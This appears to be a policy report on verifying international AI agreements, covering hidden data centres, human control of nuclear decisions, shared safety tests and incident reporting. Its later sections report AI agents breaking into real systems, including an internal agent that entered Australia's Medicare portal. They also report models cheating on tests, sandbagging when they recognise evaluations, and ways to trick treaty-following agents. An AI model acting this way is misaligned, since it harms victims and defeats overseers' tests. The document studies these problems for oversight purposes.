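North's 16,000 chips would cost about $480 million at $30,000 each, not counting the building and the power supply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists large payments and customs data among the evidence a country can examine without the other side's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that financial intelligence could reveal who is renting chips or hiring researchers. Financial tracking works best against companies, which need banks and suppliers. A government can pay from a secret military budget and transfer people it already employs.

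People may notice a secret AI project when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. People might become similarly suspicious if a dozen well-known AI researchers stopped publishing in the same month. But many companies already keep their research secret, so a halt in publishing is weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

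Employees know much more than outsiders. If each of 200 people on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. If North splits the project into 130 small sites, it hides the project from satellites but makes a report more likely, because the sites bring in many more landlords, electricians and technicians.

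The 1% is only a guess, and it could be far lower in a police state, where an informant risks prison and may have relatives who can't leave. Anonymous channels and an offer of asylum for the whole family would help.

Intelligence agencies can recruit an employee or break into a network without waiting for someone to volunteer information. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, a few days after Iran had belatedly admitted to it. But in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on the basis of intelligence about weapons that did not exist. Other governments had no good way to check those claims. If South accused North without revealing its sources, it would face distrust for the same reason.

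AI projects may also be harder to find than weapons programmes were. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace.

### Combining the methods

Suppose that, in a given year, satellites have a 30% chance of finding North's site, electricity records 40%, and whistleblowers 20%. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

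1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 66%

Over two years it would be about 89%. Several mediocre methods can therefore add up to a good one.

Detection methods are seldom independent, because one precaution can defeat several of them. Suppose half of all hidden sites are in ordinary buildings, where satellites have a 60% chance of finding them and electricity records have an 80% chance. The other half are in mines with their own generators, where neither method can find them. Across all sites, satellites average 30% and electricity records 40%. Whistleblowers have a 20% chance everywhere. The chance that at least one method finds a site is then about 94% for ordinary buildings and 20% for mines, which averages 57%. If the methods had the same average chances but were independent across all sites, it would be about 66%.

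North would pick the mine rather than choose a hiding place at random, so South would have only the 20% chance of detection that comes from whistleblowers. That chance deters North only if the penalty is very severe.

South can also use one method to guide another. With a tip about a mine, it knows where to point its satellites and which fuel deliveries to examine. Combining methods also reduces false alarms. If 1% of innocent data centres look suspicious from above and 1% have suspicious power use, either method alone would produce about 300 false alarms in a search of 30,000 data centres. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only about three innocent sites would look suspicious on both counts, and inspectors could visit all three in a week.

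South would gain most from a method that still works when North puts a data centre underground, where a better satellite wouldn't help much. For example, if chip records gave South a separate 30% chance of noticing that 16,000 chips were missing, its chance of discovering the mine would rise from 20% to 44%.

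## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and other military decisions

If North and South agree that people, not machines, will decide when to use force, a violation would be even harder to detect than an underground data centre, because North would only have to change some software in a command post that no foreigner will ever enter. Yet this is one of the few limits on military AI that American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed, at least for nuclear weapons. Its value depends on what the people in charge actually do.

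### Where AI enters a decision

AI can influence a military decision long before anyone fires a weapon. At each step, a person may have real control or be involved in name only.

| Step | What AI could do | Involvement in name only | Real control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine satellite and radar signals and report an attack | An officer passes the report on | Officers see the original signals and have time to reject the report |
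| Analysis | Summarise what the enemy seems to intend | A staff member signs the summary | Analysts who haven't read the summary form their own view |
| Target selection | Rank people, vehicles or bases to strike | An officer approves each one in seconds | An officer checks the evidence and regularly rejects targets |
| Advice | Offer a leader a short menu of responses | The leader picks one | Advisers can add options, including waiting |
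| Launch | Send the order or fire the weapon | Someone can stop it if they notice in time | Nothing fires until people act |

Specialists say a person is "in the loop" if the system waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless someone stops it. "Meaningful human control" usually requires more, such as enough time and information to decide differently from the system. But governments don't agree on these terms. SIPRI, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), found little clarity about national positions or definitions, so two governments could sign the same text and mean different things by it.

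The number of decisions a person has to make matters as much as the definition of "in the loop". An officer who has to approve 960 drone targets in an eight-hour shift has 30 seconds for each. That officer is in the loop by any definition, but can do little more than check that the picture shows a military vehicle and not a school bus.

Jack Shanahan is a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the worst nuclear risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. He thinks the public debate wrongly concentrates on that authority. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

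### Eight minutes to approve a launch

A long-range missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between continents. The invented times below illustrate how little of that half hour a leader might have for deciding how to respond.

- **Minute 0.** Sunlight reflecting off high clouds confuses South's warning satellites.
- **Minute 3.** An AI model combines the satellite data with some radar noise and reports 200 missiles on their way from North. It gives its confidence as 97%.
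- **Minute 7.** South's commanders ask the model to check again. It uses the same data and gives the same answer.
- **Minute 12.** The president joins the call and sees a map, the figure of 97% and three options, all of them nuclear strikes.
- **Minute 20.** This is the last moment to order a launch before the incoming warheads would destroy South's missiles in their silos.

The president asks whether anyone disagrees. Nobody does, because nobody in the room can say where the 97% came from, and at minute 19 the president approves the middle option. Although South can truthfully claim that a human made the decision, the model selected what the president saw and which responses were on offer, and checking its work would have taken longer than eight minutes.

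A similar false alarm happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the error. A model that combined several sources into one consistent picture might have hidden the oddity that let Petrov reject the report.

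Even a very accurate system needs a sceptical person behind it, because real attacks are so rare. Say that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be real about 91% of the time. The right response therefore depends on how likely the leader thought an attack was before the alarm. That belief comes from intelligence summaries, news and reports from ordinary military units, many of which AI may have written. This software could raise the leader's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real from 1% to 91%, but a rule about nuclear command would not cover it because it does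 not count as part of the nuclear command system.

### What governments have promised

The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would always keep a human "in the loop" for using nuclear weapons. That same year, it issued a joint statement with Britain and France on human control of launches. According to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, more than 40 countries joined the United States in a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI.

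China made a similar commitment on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). This political commitment covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, so South's president would have complied with it at minute 19.

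A year later, the UN General Assembly (2025) went further in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which called for human control over all nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they keep that control, and to state that these systems will never start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

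No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. After the committee vote, France objected, also on behalf of Britain and the United States, that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). The objection is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, while a nuclear-armed government might want AI to catch false alarms.

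But in the same statement the three countries repeated their own promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This promise goes well beyond the Lima statement because the word "informing" would cover missile warnings. The three governments therefore seem less opposed to human control than to letting the Assembly write the rule. The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

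On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 could go further than any of these, because it also concerns ordinary weapons. But Treasury Secretary Bessent, who announced it, left its scope unclear. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone strike on one truck involves a military decision but is probably not a major military action. If the understanding covers only major actions, an army could send autonomous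 drones to attack a religious minority one household at a time without breaking it.

Bessent described no way of checking the understanding, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). China's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. If both governments agreed on a sentence, as they did in Lima, or the Pentagon issued an order applying the Shenzhen understanding to American forces, that would be a good sign that it is more than a remark on television.

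### Why outsiders can't check

Human control leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph, unlike a missile silo, which stays in place for decades. The breakout time is close to zero because a technician can, within minutes, switch a system from waiting for approval to acting by itself. The technician can also switch it back before an inspector arrives.

The hashes that could help inspectors at data centres would not solve this problem. Even if South had a hash of North's launch software, it would not know whether the silos were running that version or whether North kept another for wartime.

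Governments also have a good reason to keep their command systems secret. If South learned how North's orders travel from the leader to the missile crews, it could plan to cut the connection in the first minutes of a war. North might then let local commanders launch on their own, or automate its response, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. Full inspection could therefore make both countries less safe.

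Even an inspector with full access to the equipment would not be able to tell from it whether an officer questions the machine's suggestions or routinely approves them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, recognises that limits on AI in this area would be difficult to verify, and recommends that states manage the risks by limiting themselves.

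### Partial remedies

Publishing a doctrine, as called for in the UN resolution, is the easiest step. A country's officers then know what to build and train for, and its parliament can question the government about the policy. But the doctrine can be false, or too vague to rule anything out. A useful one would specify how long a person must have to consider a warning, which original data they must be able to see, and who may waive these rules. If a government quietly dropped one of these details from a new edition, rivals would have an early sign of trouble.

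Officers from rival countries can also explain to each other how they handle false warnings. The best precedent is from the end of 1999, when Russian and American officers watched missile warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, in case computers that misread the year 2000 produced a false warning of an attack. They didn't need access to each other's launch systems. Similar teams could now compare how often their officers reject false warnings planted in exercises. If South's officers accept 98% of correct warnings and 95% of false ones, their review adds almost nothing, and South would want to know that even if it never told North.

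Wider talks have barely begun. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states held their first UN meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva in June 2026. According to the United Nations, it was an informal exchange that the General Assembly had approved by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed.

A hotline helps most when one side has made a mistake and wants to admit it. It helps much less at minute 12, because North would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Advance notice of missile tests prevents some false alarms, but only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway had told Russia about a research rocket it launched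 in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin's aides opened his nuclear briefcase.

Sealed records could help after a smaller incident. If one of North's drones killed 40 of South's border guards, North might say that an officer had mistaken them for smugglers, and South might suspect that no officer had been involved. A record could contain the drone's sensor data, what the software recommended, who approved the strike and how long the approval took. North would keep the record and send South a hash of it every hour. The hashes would follow a fixed schedule and have a fixed length, so they wouldn't reveal when North's forces were busy. After the incident, North would open that hour's record to a panel both sides accepted, which would check it against the hash.

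North could still write a false record or refuse to open a true one, though the agreement could treat refusal as a breach. The record would be no help in a nuclear war, since there might be nobody left to read it, but many wars begin with incidents like the one involving the border guards.

Physical design offers stronger protection against a machine acting alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A switch that only a hand can close would stop any software from firing the missile. To get around it, a government would have to send technicians to rewire every silo, which would take far longer than a software update, and many more people would know about it.

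The keys would not have saved South in the example, though. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the crews confirm only that the order is genuine, not that the president was well informed. Separate warning systems would help more. If satellites and radar each independently gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would give one on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even on an ordinary day, an alarm from both would then be real about 99% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from one system. But a single AI model that interprets both sets of signals can make the same mistake about each, which would remove most of this benefit. Keeping AI out of at least one of the two systems is a simple rule that a country could adopt on its own.

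More time to decide would help most. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and holding technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A country with missiles on submarines could wait to see whether a warhead explodes and still strike back. Military planners object that the leader and the land-based missiles might not survive the wait. Some slower postures are also visible, which is a major advantage for verification. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, inspectors can count the warheads, as American and Russian inspectors did for years with warheads on missiles.

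### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could try to build a treaty's rules into the AI instead of keeping AI out of a decision. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

North and South would first write a treaty for the agents to follow, which might, for example, forbid them to attack a power grid. Developers would then train the agents to consult that text, much as companies already train models to follow a written set of principles. If a general in North told an agent to plan an attack on South's grid, the agent would compare the order with the treaty and refuse. In doubtful cases it would apply the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties, or the decisions of a court the two states had set up. The paper also recommends holding each state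 legally responsible for what its agents do, so that a government can't blame the software.

North would never let South read every order it gives, and with this approach South might not need to. Agents that refused to take part in a massacre could also restore some of the resistance that is lost when machines replace people. They could stop a rogue colonel even if North's government never gave foreigners access to them.

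This depends on South knowing which agent North is using. North could show South a law-abiding agent and run a different one in its command posts, or retrain the same one until it stopped refusing. Inspectors could compare hashes and rerun some of the computations in a declared data centre, but they can't do that in a bunker or on a drone. *Treaty-Following AI* calls the mechanism verifiable only if it proves technically and legally feasible, and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty in military use.

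The general could also fool an honest agent by saying that the attack was an exercise, or by dividing it into 50 harmless-looking tasks and giving them to 50 agents. Armies would worry about the opposite error, in which an agent refuses a lawful order during a battle because the enemy has fed it false information. The proposal looks more useful, at least at first, for civilian agents in places that inspectors can enter.

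### Whether an unverifiable promise is worth making

Critics think the current promises give false comfort. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that existing initiatives don't adequately address how AI that supports decisions could lead to nuclear escalation. A government that has promised to keep a human in the loop may feel free to speed up the rest of the process. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a promise nobody can check can be broken in secret.

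The Soviet Union expected to gain a weapon by cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is hard to see what a government would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war, since its leader would be giving up the most important power a leader has. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case. It could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, although it reportedly still needed officers in a bunker to act. Most governments, most of the time, already want humans to make the launch decision, so a promise to keep it that way can hold without inspectors. The promise also gives an officer or an engineer grounds to object if someone proposes giving the decision to a machine.

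By the same reasoning, promises about warning, advice and targeting are much weaker. A government does gain by breaking these, because the side that decides faster may win, and the Pentagon openly wants AI to provide a "decision advantage". Under that pressure, a general promise of human involvement will probably weaken until one officer with 30 seconds to decide is enough to satisfy it.

Governments should therefore make the promise about launch but stop describing it as protection against the other risks. For warning and advice, the most valuable steps are those that work even if the other side cheats, such as separate sensors and more time to decide. At minute 12, a radar crew that had never seen the model's report would protect South better than North's signature on another declaration.

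## Agreeing on common safety tests and incident reports

A frontier model is easier to examine than a rival's command post, because anyone who can run the model can give it a task and see what it does. If governments used the same tests, they could agree on which models are dangerous before developers release them. They would also need prompt reports of failures that the tests missed. Governments can start common testing and incident reporting without a treaty, and several institutions already have.

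### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and what they currently lack. For example, a criminal gang with one competent programmer might want to shut down a city's waterworks. The programmer can probably break into an office computer but doesn't know how to get from there to the pumps. The test has to show whether the programmer could do it with an AI model's help.

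The testers build a copy of a waterworks network, cut off from the internet, and give the model the same access the gang could get. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, by removing its refusals, giving it hacking tools and rewriting their instructions when it gets stuck. They record how far it gets on each attempt and compare that with what programmers manage alone.

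The developer should set the threshold in advance, along with the safeguards it would trigger. It might decide that if the model reaches the pumps in one attempt out of ten, only vetted security companies can use it without a filter on their requests. The threshold should be lower than the level that would be dangerous, because testers will miss some of the model's ability and attackers will have longer to work with it.

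Testers need many attempts to show that a model rarely succeeds. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

### What two countries have to share

Two honest institutes can test the same model and disagree. Say that South's institute gives the model one attempt at each task, and it succeeds 20% of the time. North's institute allows ten attempts. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model solves a task at least once is

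1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

With a threshold of 50%, the model counts as safe in South and dangerous in North. North's method is fairer for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again. It is less fair for biology, where a novice often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The two institutes would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools, how long testers spend on elicitation and how to score partial success. They would also need proof that both tests used the same version of the model and that its safeguards were off each time. A hash of the weights could confirm the version. To check the scoring, each team could grade the other's records without seeing the original grades.

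The test questions are the hardest part to share. A rival could use them to train its model to pass, and a weapons programme could use a good set of questions about weapons to work out what it needs to know. Each country could write half the questions and keep them secret until the test runs at a neutral data centre.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have already tested models together, evaluating Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Even these close allies still haven't settled on one method. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the two institutes.

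### What the biology tests found

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory found no significant effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a virus harmless to people.

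Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped somewhat with the intermediate steps, since the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

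So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on people like these, but not against a moderate one.

Anthropic's own judgements sound more worrying. It uses a lower threshold, CB-1, for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

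This doesn't contradict the trial, partly because models had improved for more than a year. But the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards about a month before the trial began. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help. Hong and colleagues asked whether they could show that AI made a difference, while Anthropic asked whether it could rule one out. A plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 is too wide for either conclusion.

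A treaty would have to specify who bears this burden of proof, and the answer should probably depend on how much harm the safeguard itself would do. A filter that blocks questions about weapons barely affects most users, so it makes sense to require one whenever a developer can't rule out that its model would give serious help with weapons. Keeping a model off the market could do patients a lot of harm, so that should require stronger evidence.

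The trial's great advantage is that it measured how well people could do practical laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never gave the models an image. On the other hand, participants received an equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain despite obstacles such as DNA order screening. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the newest models were more capable.

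A developer that tests its newest model before release is judging its own product, often from written tasks and expert opinion. These judgements are getting harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes the finding that its Mythos 5 model stayed below CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5's successor, highlighted how much the assessment depended on labour-intensive tests with people.

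Even a correct assessment of a model won't prevent misuse if its safeguards don't work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An agreement should therefore require regular tests of safeguards as well as models.

### Institutes, promises and standards

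The main forum for common tests is a network of national AI institutes, which was founded in November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have formed their own institutes, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but neither belongs to the network. The network therefore can't yet produce test results that the United States and China both helped to obtain.

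The network had completed three joint exercises by July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the third covered AI agents, with tasks on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The exercises help institutes see where their methods differ, but the listed subjects of the second and third do not include biological weapons. The AI Security Institute's list of participants in the third exercise also does not include the United States.

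At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. They have since published a document on best practice. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting and remains active. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's work and that CAISI would keep advocating American interests. CAISI has little money to do so, with 2026 funding of about $10 million according to News Times, while the British government has committed £360 million to its own institute.

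At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies from the United States, China, South Korea and elsewhere agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

By March 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies had published the promised framework, and none of the 12 was Chinese. Because each company chose its own thresholds, two frameworks could treat the same model differently. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable given the competition, but if several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for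 all of them. A common rule would reduce the pressure to relax safeguards when a rival does.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further because developers can follow it to show that they comply with a law, the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires tests for risks from weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, usually with independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, under which the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and the Act applies only to models on the European market.

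Technical standards bodies have the broadest membership. American and Chinese experts both work on the joint AI committee of the ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, which published a standard for managing AI in 2023. The standard requires a company to have a process for assessing risks, but it doesn't specify a dangerous capability or a pass mark. The committee could add a standard for testing methods, such as how to count attempts and how to report the techniques used to draw out a model's capabilities. The committee would be poorly suited to setting thresholds, because a standard often takes about three years to write and models change much faster.

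A clear sign of trouble would be a developer releasing a model on schedule after it had failed a common test.

### Letting outsiders into a company

Testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its developer is building the next one. An outsider needs access to the company to find that out. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got some of this access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

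METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis. If it is roughly right, test results and compute thresholds will become outdated sooner than negotiators expect.

The team also found a problem that Anthropic's public documents did not reveal. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

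The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording hid how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An earlier review also had an effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it.

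The public has to take much of the November finding on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing that evidence could increase the danger. Redaction mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where disclosed in the report.

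METR handled the redactions sensibly by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A Chinese official is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about hidden evidence, though an American reader may. An international version would need evaluators from both countries to see the full record, with redactions only in what they publish. Redactions that grew each year, or began to cover the conclusions, would be an early sign that the arrangement was failing.

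All this access also depends on the companies' consent. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. A company could withdraw access after an embarrassing result. The independent checks proposed in Britain's Manchester Compact would have the same weakness unless each government gave its evaluators a legal right to examine models.

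### When the results mislead

Models can distort their own test results. A model can cheat, for example by finding the answers stored on the test computer, and so look more skilled than it is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Models can also hide their skill by holding back when they recognise a test.

Repeating a test in a second country doesn't solve this, because the model can mislead both institutes in the same way. The institutes should read the full record of what the model did, not just its score. They should also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, where it is less likely to treat a task as a test. If the model performs much better for customers than for testers, the test probably underestimated its abilities.

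Testing can also cause an incident. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute then found that some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Any international rule on reporting incidents should therefore apply to government testers as well as companies.

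Deciding what to do after a test gives a correct result is harder. The AI Security Institute (2026) told Prime Minister Burnham in a letter on 29 November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

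If that is right, a threshold that only triggers more safeguards may not protect anyone, because the safeguards may fail. Common tests would then need a second, higher threshold at which the developer stops releasing the model, using it internally or training it. Governments could agree fairly soon on how to test for the lower threshold, but discussing the higher one would reopen all the disagreements about a halt.

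### The Medicare breach

News of an AI incident can spread slowly, as it did after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government gave to parliament.

Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. Early on 19 June, local time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

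OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

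The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's delay in sending the email accounts for only about a third of the time between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, and the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. Rules requiring faster reporting would have fixed only part of the delay.

### What a report should contain and how fast it should travel

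A common reporting form would help the recipient see at once that an AI system had acted without permission. Such a report is more urgent than an ordinary tip about a software flaw.

| What to report | Why the recipient needs it | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident began and when the developer noticed, in universal time | To search the right records and measure the delay | 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in California |
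| What the system did, and to whom | To close the hole and warn other targets | The agent had tried another health agency first |
| Its instructions, and which safeguards were off | To judge whether it was an accident or an attack | The task was research on medical spending |
| Which model it was, and whether copies are still running | To stop it and look for the same behaviour elsewhere | An internal agent, not a public product |
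| What it took or changed, and what remains unknown | To decide whom to protect first | It read files and created a small test file |
| A person who will answer at any hour | To ask questions and confirm that the report is real | The email went to a public inbox |

The EU's code of practice already sets deadlines for a first report to regulators. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A five-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the Medicare report forward by more than three weeks.

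Five days is still too long when the states are rivals, because the victim might have retaliated by then. World Health Organization rules give a country 24 hours to report an outbreak once it has judged that it may be an international emergency. A similar limit would suit incidents in which an AI system enters computers in another country. The first report could be a phone call with three or four facts, followed by the full form within three days and an account of the causes within about two months.

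The developer should call its own government and the affected one at the same time, so that neither can withhold the news. If the affected government is a rival, the call could go through a state channel, such as the one the United States and China have promised to set up. The report should stay confidential until the victim has fixed the flaw, and then the developer should publish what other companies need to know.

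If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer notices an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents, so an agreement must also require monitoring. Developers could check daily what their agents send to outside computers. The British institute caught its own incident through unusual data transfers. Such checks would produce many false alarms across billions of runs, so companies should report urgently only when an agent has entered someone else's system or caused harm. A monthly summary would be enough for near misses.

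Those who report honestly also need some protection. American pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which has helped the aviation authorities learn about errors that didn't end in a crash. An AI developer that promptly reported an accident could get similar treatment, provided it still compensated the victims. The protection shouldn't cover a company that ignored the same fault twice.

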